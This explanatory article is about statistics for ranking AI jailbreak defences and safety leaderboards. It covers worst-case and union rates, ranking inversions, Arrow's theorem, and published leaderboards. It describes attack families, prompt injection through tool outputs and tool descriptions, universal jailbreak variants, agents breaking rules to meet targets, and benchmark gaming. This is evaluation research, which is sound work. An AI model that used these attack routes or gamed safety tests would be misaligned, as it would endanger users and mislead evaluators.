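The union rate doesn't have this problem, since it counts broken requests instead of picking the highest of several noisy averages. But judge errors accumulate in it, as they do over repeated tries, and a false positive rate of 1% could make 30% of requests look broken after 36 attempts each. False positives are unlikely to explain much of the 43% union rate that Maple and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. The judge recorded no successes among the 2,400 answers from 24 of the 36 combinations, so it seldom mistook that kind of failure for a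 success.

### When no attack succeeds

A worst-family rate of 0% is easy to misread as proof of safety. If an attack truly succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack family has no successes in 100 attempts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 2.95%, which is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a true rate of 3%, someone with 50 independent tries would have a 78% chance of at least one success. If all six of the company's families had no successes in 50 attempts each, the true rate of the worst family could still be almost 6%.

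This limit accounts only for chance in the tested attacks, not for a new attack family, a stronger version of an old one or a harmful answer that the judge missed. Goodfellow describes the result of a combined attack as a lower bound on the true worst case. Although a high union rate proves that the defence has a weakness, testers may miss a weakness and report a low rate.

### Longer lists and larger budgets

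Adding an attack can raise the worst-family rate and the union rate but never lower them. A company that tests 40 attacks will therefore tend to publish a worse figure than a competitor that tests four, even if the first company's product is safer. Both rates can also rise with the attacker's budget, so two systems' rates are comparable only if the systems faced the same attacks with the same budgets.

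Adding a near-copy of an existing dataset distorts worst-case figures less than averages. When the company added a second role-play dataset, the family average changed from favouring B to favouring A. The worst-family rate would remain 80% for A and 40% for B, and the union would rise only if the new prompts broke requests that no earlier prompt had broken. The tail mean is less stable, because a second adaptive-search dataset with the same rates as the first would raise the mean of the worst two families to 80% for A and 40% for B.

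However, a single attack can decide the result. Zhang and colleagues tested the preprocessor on ten combinations of guard and model. It did not significantly lower the union for any of them when all eleven attacks were included, but it did for nine when the code attack was left out. Only the code attack clearly became more successful with the preprocessor, which cancelled most of the improvement against the others. Zhang and colleagues openly report that their result depends on whether this attack is included. Any evaluator with request-level records can check for such dependence by leaving out each attack in turn.

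Worst-case figures also don't reflect how rare an attack is or how many resources it requires. An adaptive search that takes hundreds of calls to the model counts the same as a sentence that anyone can copy. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set resources aside because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, but a company deciding where to spend its money has to consider them.

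Finally, the worst-family rate depends only on the worst family. If B's rate rose to 39% against all five other families, its worst-family rate would still be 40%, although it would protect users much less. When nearly every defence fails badly against some attack, worst-case scores can't distinguish between them. The three best worst-case scores in *MultiRobustBench* were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. The classifiers that achieved them ranked only fourth to sixth on average performance, and few buyers would choose one for an extra quarter of a point.

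### Choosing between the worst case and the average

The worst case is the right summary when the attacker can freely choose the type of attack, attempts take little effort and a single success could do serious damage. These conditions hold for a model that could give real help with a weapon and for an agent with access to a company's bank account. If the attacker can also switch methods between requests, the union rate is a better summary than the worst-family rate.

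A worst-case summary is misleading when harm builds up from many ordinary misuses. In the invented traffic mix used earlier, where almost all requests are direct, a company that chose B for its lower worst-family rate would have more than eight times as many successful attacks as with A.

If the company can run A and B together, it may not have to choose between them. An attempt would then have to get past both, so each attack family's success rate should be no higher than the lower of its two present rates, which means at most 1% for direct requests and 40% for adaptive search. But harmless requests would also have to pass both defences.

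Studies disagree about how much usefulness is lost by combining defences. Luo (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was best against every attack, but that well-chosen combinations were much safer with little loss of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining different kinds of defence gave the lowest union of any set-up they tried, but it refused far too many harmless requests for practical use. Luo tested only direct, single-message attacks, while Zhang and colleagues used disguised attacks and measured refusals on harmless requests that look dangerous. Those harder conditions probably explain much of the disagreement.

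## How rankings change with the attacks and the rule

If the company can run only one of its two defences, it has to choose between them, and the summaries covered so far rank them differently. A is ahead on the pooled rate and the median. It also leads the head-to-head count, with the lower success rate in four of the six families. B is ahead on the family average and the worst-family rate.

B's lead on the family average also depends on which attacks the testers happened to include. Leaving out one family at a time gives these averages:

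| Family left out (invented data) | Defence A | Defence B | Safer defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 25.0% | B |
| Direct requests | 32.0% | 27.0% | B |
| Role play | 31.2% | 26.0% | B |
| Encodings | 30.2% | 26.0% | B |
| Optimised suffixes | 31.2% | 25.0% | B |
| Multi-turn | 20.2% | 24.0% | A |
| Adaptive search | 16.2% | 22.0% | A |

The order reverses if the testers drop either of the interactive families.

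The company can estimate how much the choice of families matters. A's rate minus B's is −14, −15, −10, −20, 30 and 40 points in the six families, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 26.1. If the six families are a random sample of possible attack families, the standard error of the mean is 26.1/√6, or 10.7 points. The 95% interval is then 1.8 ± 27 points, so across attack families in general, A could be anywhere from 26 points safer than B on average to 29 points less safe. The standard error given earlier for the same gap was 2.5 points because it covered only chance variation within these six families.

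### Measuring agreement between rankings

Two rankings contain a ranking inversion when one puts system X above system Y and the other puts Y above X. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Kendall's tau turns the count into a score:

tau = (pairs in the same order − inverted pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, it equals 1 minus twice the share of inverted pairs, so a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are inverted. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties. Another common measure, Spearman's rho, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

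Kendall's W can measure agreement among more than two rankings. Suppose m benchmarks each rank the same n systems, and let Rᵢ be the sum of system i's ranks. If the benchmarks agree, the best system has a low sum and the worst a high one, but the sums are close together if the benchmarks disagree.

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here R̄ is the average of the rank sums. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every system has the same rank sum. Unrelated rankings give a W of 1/m on average, so with four benchmarks a W of 0.25 is no evidence of agreement.

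None of these measures accounts for the size of the difference between models, so a swap between two models that were a tenth of a point apart counts the same as a swap between two that were 60 points apart.

### The same text in a different place

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how far a ranking depends on where an attack enters a system. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks, such as paying bills, while an attacker tries to divert it with planted text. The attacker controlled one of the agent's software tools and placed the same text either at the end of the tool's output or at the end of the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing tools. The two conditions were otherwise identical.

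Averaged over all the models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time in tool output and 31.5% in tool descriptions. The difference was much larger for some individual models. The table shows results for six models, each averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
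| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A tester who used only attacks through tool output would report that Gemini-3-Flash is 46 points safer than GPT-4.1, while one who used only attacks through tool descriptions would report that GPT-4.1 is 68 points safer. Of the 15 pairs among these six models, 8 change order between the two attack types, which gives a tau of (7 − 8)/15, or −0.07.

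Across all 13 models, 35 of the 78 pairs (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) are inverted, which gives a tau of 0.10. Two unrelated rankings would invert half the pairs on average, so the ranking for one position is almost no help in predicting the ranking for the other. The share of inverted pairs ranges from 38.5% on travel tasks to 57.7% on general office work.

Some of these inversions are probably due to chance, because many of the success rates come from only 25 to 144 attempts. Even two tests with the text in the same position would rank some models with similar success rates differently. But chance can't explain the overall pattern. A statistical model that lets the effect of position differ between AI models fits the 6,830 attempts far better than one that assumes the same effect for all of them (chi-squared 1,036 on 12 degrees of freedom).

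Inversions can be frequent even when most models have no large hidden weakness. For each model, Sakib and colleagues subtracted the result for tool output from the model's worse result. The average difference was 9.1 points but the median was 1.4, because Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the total. Without those two models, the average is 2.1 points.

They then asked whether a tester could predict which position is riskier. For each model, they found the riskier position on three of the four sets of tasks and used it to attack the model on the fourth. The prediction was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases. Attacks in the predicted position succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always using tool output and 46.5% for using the position that turned out to be riskier in each case. With only 13 models, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from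 59.6% to 92.3%, and the interval for the gain over always using tool output (6.6 points, calculated before rounding) runs from −1.5 to 18.2. The method also needs earlier results for the same model, since results from other developers' models did not predict the riskier position nearly as well.

Defences can change order in the same way. On banking tasks with three of the models, Sakib and colleagues tried reminding the model of its real task by repeating the user's request after each tool's output. This cut the success rate of attacks in tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time with the reminder and 51.1% without it. A filter that withholds tools the task doesn't seem to need stopped every attack in both positions, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

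The attacker's aim can matter as much as the point of entry. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares recent models under injections with different aims. On language tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest ASR (9.6%) when the attacker wanted an incorrect result, while Claude Opus 5 had the lowest (4.1%) when the attacker wanted something harmful. Claude's ASR for incorrect results was 19.2%, so which of the two models ranks as safer depends on the attacker's aim.

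### Do safety benchmarks disagree completely?

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping claim about unstable rankings. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to reach a performance target. Some of their results are below, where a higher figure is always meant to indicate a less safe model.

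| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Llama 4 Maverick could not complete AgentHarm, so Li and colleagues calculated W for the other 11 models. They obtained 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the four rankings agree no more than random rankings would.

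That conclusion is weaker than it looks. On InjecAgent, 10 of the 11 models scored zero, and Grok's 2% is a single success in 50 attempts, so this benchmark contributes almost nothing to any ranking. The other benchmarks also measure different risks. A model that refuses to help criminals may still follow instructions planted in an email. Low agreement between such tests would be a reason to report them separately, but it wouldn't show that any of them is unreliable.

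Other papers' results also cast serious doubt on the AgentDojo column. Li and colleagues report that injections succeeded every time against GPT-5.4. Sakib and colleagues, who used tool output in the same benchmark, found that none succeeded. In *On Task, Off Track*, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded on the first attempt no more than 2.2% of the time against any of seven models. On a different platform for testing agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injections succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 but only 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues report 100% for both models.

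One possible explanation is that the column shows the share of attacks that failed, not the share that succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated the success rate as 1 minus a score called "security". They apparently used the version of the benchmark in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, because they included a set of tasks that the US AI Safety Institute had added to it. Its documentation defines "security" in two incompatible ways, as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. If the score is the success rate, subtracting it from 1 gives the failure rate. The correct ASR would then be 0% for GPT-5.4, as in Sakib and colleagues' test, and 45% for GPT-OSS-20B, close to the 42.4% in that test.

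Li and colleagues argue that the scores of 100% are genuine because very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They also point out that the models' order was similar across four of AgentDojo's sets of tasks. However, the order would be just as consistent if every score were reversed, so only the raw logs could show whether the scores are genuine.

W depends heavily on the answer. Calculated from the published, rounded scores with the usual correction for ties, W is 0.19, still below the 0.25 expected from unrelated rankings. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56, and unrelated rankings would agree that strongly only about once in 70 tests. Much of this agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe model on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the other three benchmarks give a W of 0.48.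 Unrelated rankings would be expected to give 0.33, so this agreement could easily be chance. The study therefore does not establish that safety rankings are unrelated, and correcting the column might reverse its main finding.

### Changes that leave rankings alone

Other studies have found rankings that barely change. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models in ten made-up applications, such as a travel planner and a legal assistant, each with three levels of protection. Players of an online game had written 194,331 attacks, and the researchers selected the 210 strongest. To check how much the ranking depended on this selection, they tried three times as many attacks, an equal number from the players assigned to each model, and a set without the strongest attacks. They also left out each attack when testing the model it was written for. Most of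 the ranking stayed the same after every change, and the quality of the attacks affected it most.

Bazinska and colleagues also replaced the mean over attacks with the maximum, and again the ranking hardly changed. They took the most successful attack within each test situation but still averaged over all the situations, so a model that failed completely in one application and resisted well in the other nine would still get a good score. Their result therefore does not contradict the example of A and B, where the worst-family rate and the pooled rate give opposite orders. It shows that it matters little how an evaluator combines similar attacks on one target. To test the company's problem, they would have had to take the maximum over different kinds of attack. When they split the results by what the attacker was trying to make the model do, the best and worst models were not always the same.

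Bazinska and colleagues found weaker agreement in one of their checks. An AI model rewrote the attacks to fit new applications, then rewrote them again to fit the original ones. Spearman's rho between the original ranking and the ranking with these rewritten attacks was 0.57. They report that about 90% of random rankings would agree less than that. That percentage is consistent with a ranking of seven models, but with 34 models it would be above 99.9%. The check may therefore have covered only the seven models that the players attacked. A rho of 0.57 among seven models is weak evidence of stability.

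The judge's instructions are another possible source of inversions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One AI judge applied each version to the same saved answers from six models, which had each responded to 400 HarmBench requests. Depending only on the wording, the judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. But the average tau between the 12 rankings was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), which means that any two rankings ordered, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently.

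The scores moved much more than the ranks because a stricter wording raised the rates of most models together. Most models that swapped places had similar rates. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often the order of two models differed between at least two wordings. This happened in 83.6% of the resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in no more than 1% for any pair that included DeepSeek V3, the least safe model. When three AI models shared the judging, the average tau fell to 0.74. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human labels, so a stable ranking could still be wrong.

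Changes to the rest of the test procedure can have larger effects. *SafetyRepro* examines five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, toxic language and over-refusal, where choices such as the prompt template or the scoring rule reversed the order of some pairs of models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge with ten models. Standardising the procedures moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Model rankings on two pairs of very similar tasks had a tau-b of only 0.29 and 0.24, largely because one benchmark gave partial credit and the other did not. A single underlying factor still explained 95% of the variation in scores, but such a factor can reflect a few very large gaps between models without settling the order of the close ones.

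These findings are reasonably consistent. Making a test harder or stricter for every system changes the scores but reorders only the systems that were already close. Systems that were far apart can swap places when a change exposes different weaknesses in different systems, such as moving the planted text from a tool's output to its description. The company's switch from static to interactive attacks is this second kind of change, so the stability that Bazinska and colleagues found is not a reason to expect its rankings to hold.

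### Datasets as voters

Some disagreement remains even with unlimited data and a perfect judge, because there is no neutral way to merge conflicting rankings. Economists and political theorists have studied this problem in elections, where voters correspond to datasets, candidates to systems, and each ballot to a dataset's ranking of the systems from best to worst.

The mean win rate is a popular voting rule. On each dataset, a system's win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats, and the mean win rate averages these shares over all datasets. When only A and B are compared, A has a mean win rate of 67% and B has 33%. The rule uses only the order of the systems within each dataset, so an evaluator can combine scores on different scales, such as an ASR and a grade from 0 to 10. For the same reason, a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 40 points.

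The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this ordinal kind has a defect. With three or more candidates, no rule that works only from the voters' rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the votes are.
- If every voter puts X above Y, the result puts X above Y.
- The order of X and Y in the result depends only on how the voters order X and Y, and not on any other candidate.
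- No single voter decides the result alone.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Suppose the company adds two more invented defences. Against every static family, E has an ASR of 30% and F has 35%. Against every interactive family, E has 50% and F has 55%. Both are worse than B in all six families, so nobody would choose either. Each defence now has three rivals in six families, or 18 comparisons:

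| Defence (invented data) | Wins in static families | Wins in interactive families | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 67% |
| B | 8 | 6 | 78% |
| E | 4 | 4 | 44% |
| F | 0 | 2 | 11% |

B has overtaken A, although no result for either has changed, because B beats both newcomers in every attack family and A loses to them in the interactive ones. A developer could exploit this by entering weak variants of its own product. The benchmark project HELM used mean scores for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison.

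Counting head-to-head majorities avoids this problem, since only the results of A and B affect their order. But the majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three attack families rank defences X, Y and Z as X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two of the three families. No ranking fits all three results, so this rule fails Arrow's first condition.

The theorem does not apply to the family average, because the average uses the size of each success rate as well as the order. But averaging requires a stronger assumption, that ten points mean the same in every family. A drop from 15% to 5% on direct requests would have to matter as much as a drop from 80% to 70% on adaptive search.

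*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to illustrate a trade-off in benchmarks with several tasks. If all the datasets rank the systems in nearly the same order, the overall ranking is stable, but the extra datasets add little information. The more the datasets' rankings differ, the more the overall ranking can shift with small changes, such as adding an irrelevant system. If a safety benchmark covers very different attacks, a single overall ranking will therefore have some instability.

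Gordienko and colleagues themselves study deliberate manipulation. A developer can train a model on some of a benchmark's datasets to raise its rank, much as a campaign might bribe some of the voters. They ask how many datasets the developer needs to reach first place. For the ordinary mean, the answer is the smallest k for which

sum of the k largest possible gains ≥ number of datasets × gap to the leader's mean

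For the other rules, they calculated the minimum with similar formulas or an optimisation program. They applied all of them to two benchmarks of general ability, trying to promote each model in turn. The table gives the median share of datasets required.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 54% | 28% |
| Median | 50% | 40% |
| Head-to-head majority | 50% | 51% |
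| Mean win rate | 92% | 78% |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate because the leader beats most rivals on most datasets, so a challenger has to do well almost everywhere. Under the mean, a few very large gains can make up for mediocre results elsewhere. For example, A could overtake B on the family average if its developers cut only the success rate of adaptive search, from 80% to below 69%.

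The calculation assumes that training on a dataset brings a perfect score there and does no harm elsewhere, which favours developers who cheat. The medians also include many weak models that nobody would try to promote. Only about 1% of the models on BIG-Bench Hard could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the mean, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate. No one has shown that the percentages carry over to safety benchmarks. There, training against a tested attack is not always cheating, because users benefit if the model then resists that attack in real use. The ranking misleads readers who take the improvement as evidence about attacks that the developers did not train against.

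### Reporting only the order that the data support

Evaluators can show how stable a ranking is by bootstrapping it, which means ranking the systems again on thousands of random resamples of the results. They can then report how often each system came first, or the range of ranks it held. If the company resamples the attempts within each family, B leads on the family average in about 76% of the resamples, while A leads on the pooled rate in nearly all of them.

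That near-certainty applies only to the pooled rate for this set of attacks. To see how much the choice of attack families matters, the company can resample whole families by drawing six at random from its list, with replacement, so that one draw might include adaptive search twice and leave out role play. B then leads on the family average in only about 60% of the draws. This percentage is rough because there are so few families, and near-copies in the list would make the ranking seem more certain than it is.

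Leaving out one family at a time is simpler and shows which families the result depends on. The company could report that B's lead on the family average depends on including both interactive families. Testers should leave out near-copies together, as when holding out whole datasets.

The most cautious approach is to rank one system above another only if it does at least as well in every family and better in at least one. The result is a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. Among the company's four defences, B ranks above E, and E above F. A can't be ranked against any of them, because it beats all three in the static families and loses to all three in the interactive ones. Both A and B rank above having no defence. A partial order meets Arrow's other conditions by not requiring a complete ranking, and adding E and F can't change how A compares with B.

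In the results of Sakib and colleagues, the partial order ranks two models if their order is the same for tool output and tool descriptions. Leaving ties aside, it ranks 43 of the 78 pairs. For example, it places GPT-5.4 above Gemini-3-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B above GPT-4.1, but it does not rank Gemini-3-Flash against GPT-4.1.

This method does not rank A and B, so a buyer choosing between them still has to decide which attacks matter. Fewer pairs can be ranked as testers add families, because a single loss is enough to leave a pair unranked. Some of those losses will be due to chance. If one system's true lead in each of six families equals the standard error of the difference, it will come out ahead in all six only about 35% of the time. Evaluators can allow for this by ignoring losses within the margin of error, provided that each family has enough attempts to reveal a serious loss.

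## How published leaderboards combine results, and what a full report contains

Most buyers see only a leaderboard, not a table like the company's. The leaderboard's operators have already chosen the attacks, the weights and the rule for combining the results. Operators of the main public leaderboards have made very different choices, and their rules would give different results on whether defence A or defence B is safer.

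### A price for a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. It covers requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks that can combine into more than 100 million variants. They tested 1,000 variants that a program assembled at random and 500 that one experienced tester designed by hand.

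The leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks, meaning variants that succeed on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more of the five domains. To save money, the researchers tried each variant on 8 requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from a domain if it failed on more than half. This screening removes few variants that would have qualified, since one with a true success rate of 75% passes the first screen 97% of the time.

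| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants (95% interval) | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (50 to 80) | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (11 to 28) | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs in the last column are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who screens variants cheaply, confirms the promising ones and stops at the first that works:

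cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried per success × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor comes from an effective sample size, which counts near-duplicate jailbreaks as less than one each:

N = (w₁ + … + wₖ)² / Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the chance that variant i passes both the screen and the confirmation. The overlap ρᵢⱼ is the number of building blocks that variants i and j share, divided by the number that appear in either, excluding blocks that every variant contains. The sum runs over all pairs, including each variant with itself, where ρ is 1. The redundancy factor is the value N would have if no two different variants overlapped, divided by the actual N. Ten jailbreaks with equal w and no overlap have an N of 10 and a factor of 1. If ρ is 0.5 for every pair of different jailbreaks, N falls to 100/55, or 1.8, and the estimated cost is multiplied by 5.5.

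This factor is better understood as a judgement that ten versions of one trick count as one weakness, much like the decision to merge near-copies of a dataset. It does not really describe search time, because someone who tries variants in random order will, on average, reach the first success just as soon whether the successes are alike or not.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. By the simple average, Grok 4.5 is cheapest to break in the cyber domain, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where random search found anything, at $206. The dollar figures also depend heavily on the assumed attacker. Grok 4.5's median cost across domains is $164 with the standard screen and $925 for an attacker who skips screening.

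Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, they are 95% confident that finding one by their method, if one exists, would cost at least about $14,200. This lower limit is the same for all twelve combinations of model and domain without a find, so it cannot be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. Working variants could also still be numerous, because zero successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%, which would be 300,000 variants out of 100 million.

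The leaderboard also excludes adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic. They wanted to test many variants on many requests, and running an adaptive search for each would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can work especially well against the most robust models. Franco's tree search, for example, worked about 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's announcement describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

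A model could also have a perfect record under the 75% threshold even if every variant succeeded on 70% of requests. Judge errors make the threshold harder to reach. In a sample labelled by people, the judge missed 23.6% of true successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, by the earlier formula for judge error, a variant must truly succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of true successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would be expected to score 67%, below the threshold.

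This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because expert variants reached the threshold in biology ten times against the older Grok 4.3, so the judge must miss fewer successes for some variants than for others. Timm and colleagues argue that missed successes do not change the comparison between models, which is reasonable given how large the gaps are, but comparisons between domains are less reliable.

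If each attack family in the company's table were one variant, only adaptive search against A would pass the threshold, at 80%. FAR.AI's rules exclude that attack, and A's next-highest rate is 60%, so A and B would tie at zero universal jailbreaks.

### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, from MLCommons, gives each system one of five grades instead of a price. The safety benchmark sends 12,000 private prompts in each language, covering twelve kinds of hazard, and counts the answers that violate a written standard. MLCommons awards "Excellent" to a system with less than 0.1% violating answers. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference:

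| Grade | Violating answers, compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Less than half as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

According to MLCommons, the reference combines two of the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A grade therefore shows how a system compares with good small models. If those models are weak against some attack, a system that is also weak against it can still get a good grade for that attack.

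With the undefended model in the company's table as the reference, both defences earn "Very Good", because A's pooled rate is 0.25 times the undefended rate and B's is 0.49 times. They also earn it on the family average. Grading each family separately is of limited help, because A would still get "Good" for adaptive search. Those attacks succeed 80% of the time against A and 90% against the undefended model, and "Good" requires only that a system be about as safe as the reference.

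MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark. For version 1.0, published in October 2026, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first as written and then disguised by eleven single-message attacks. They report the same five grades, with the second-best small model on undisguised requests as the reference, and a new measure:

Resilience Gap = safe answers without an attack − safe answers under attack

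On average across all models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. These overall figures don't show how widely results varied by hazard and attack type. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Role play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, while encodings, direct overrides and small alterations to the text succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

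An unsafe system can have a small gap. For example, a system that helps with half of all harmful requests, disguised or not, has a gap of zero. Three of the eight models had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues cannot tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode.

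These three models also complicate an earlier finding. Using version 0.5, MLCommons reported that all 39 models did worse under attack than their safety ratings, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same drop for every model tested. But the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the change is not evidence that models have become safer.

Maple and colleagues publish their judge's error rates, which few benchmark builders do. On answers that people had labelled, the judge passed 16.4% of the violating ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as violating. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would be expected to report at least 37.9% violations however safe the system, and the overall figure under attack was 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than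 most, so nobody can use their error rates to correct the published results. Maple and colleagues warn that the percentages are not precise, and argue that comparing every system with the same reference cancels part of the error. They withhold each system's results by hazard and attack category until they can give margins of error.

Both AILuminate benchmarks use single messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on the same models. The differences ranged from −35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite to +55 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco has a commercial interest because it sells AI security products, but a spread that wide means a single-turn grade is a poor guide to how a model handles multi-turn attacks.

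### Averages, counts and balanced scores

PandaBench ranks models by average ASR. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models against 19 attack methods, with nine defences and with none. An attack succeeds only if the judge gives the answer the maximum score of 10, so partial help counts as safe.

Shen and colleagues' average gives each attack equal weight, so the five stock role-play templates among the 21 columns in their table together get almost a quarter of the total. But they also publish the table, so readers can see how results vary by attack. GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE both have an average attack success rate of 3%. Rewriting a request in the past tense worked 16% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 2% on Phi-3.5-MoE, while an automated random search worked 0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 25% on Phi-3.5-MoE. GLM-4-plus averages 7%, but the random search worked on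 it 47% of the time.

The defences show the same pattern as A and B:

| Defence | Past tense | Random search | Average of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording each message | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| A prompt that puts safety first | 6% | 28% | 6% |
| None | 20% | 35% | 12% |

PandaBench reports no margins of error for these averages. It does plot each defence's ASR against the computing it uses and the quality of the model's answers to ordinary questions. Under PandaBench's rule, B would rank just above A, with their family averages 1.8 points apart.

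Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, counted failures instead. Its *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts written by ten professional testers. It ranked models only on answers that three specialists agreed were seriously harmful. Less serious failures, such as writing phishing emails on request, did not affect the ranking. This amounts to a severity weight of 1 for high harm and 0 for everything else.

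Scale AI printed a margin of error beside each count, and these margins show that the order at the top is uncertain. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 ± 8 harmful answers, and GPT-4 Turbo came sixth with 20 ± 11. If the two counts are independent, the margin for their difference is √(8² + 11²), or about 14, which is more than the difference of 12. GPT-4o came last with 67 ± 17, and its gap from Gemini 1.5 Pro is far too large to be due to chance. Scale AI gave results by attack tactic only to the developers, because publishing them could help attackers. If every successful attack in the company's table did serious harm, Scale AI's rule would rank A first, with 100 failures in 1,000 attempts against B's 195.

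The last of these leaderboards tries to stop developers from buying safety with uselessness. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, collected 57 safety datasets, including some that test whether a model refuses harmless requests. They then combine the average safety score x with a capability score y, both between 0 and 1:

overall score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The overall score measures how close a model comes to perfect safety and perfect capability. A model with 0.7 for both safety and capability gets an overall score of 0.70. One with 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for capability gets 0.64, although its simple average is also 0.70. The researchers rejected the simple average because it does not reward balance between the two.

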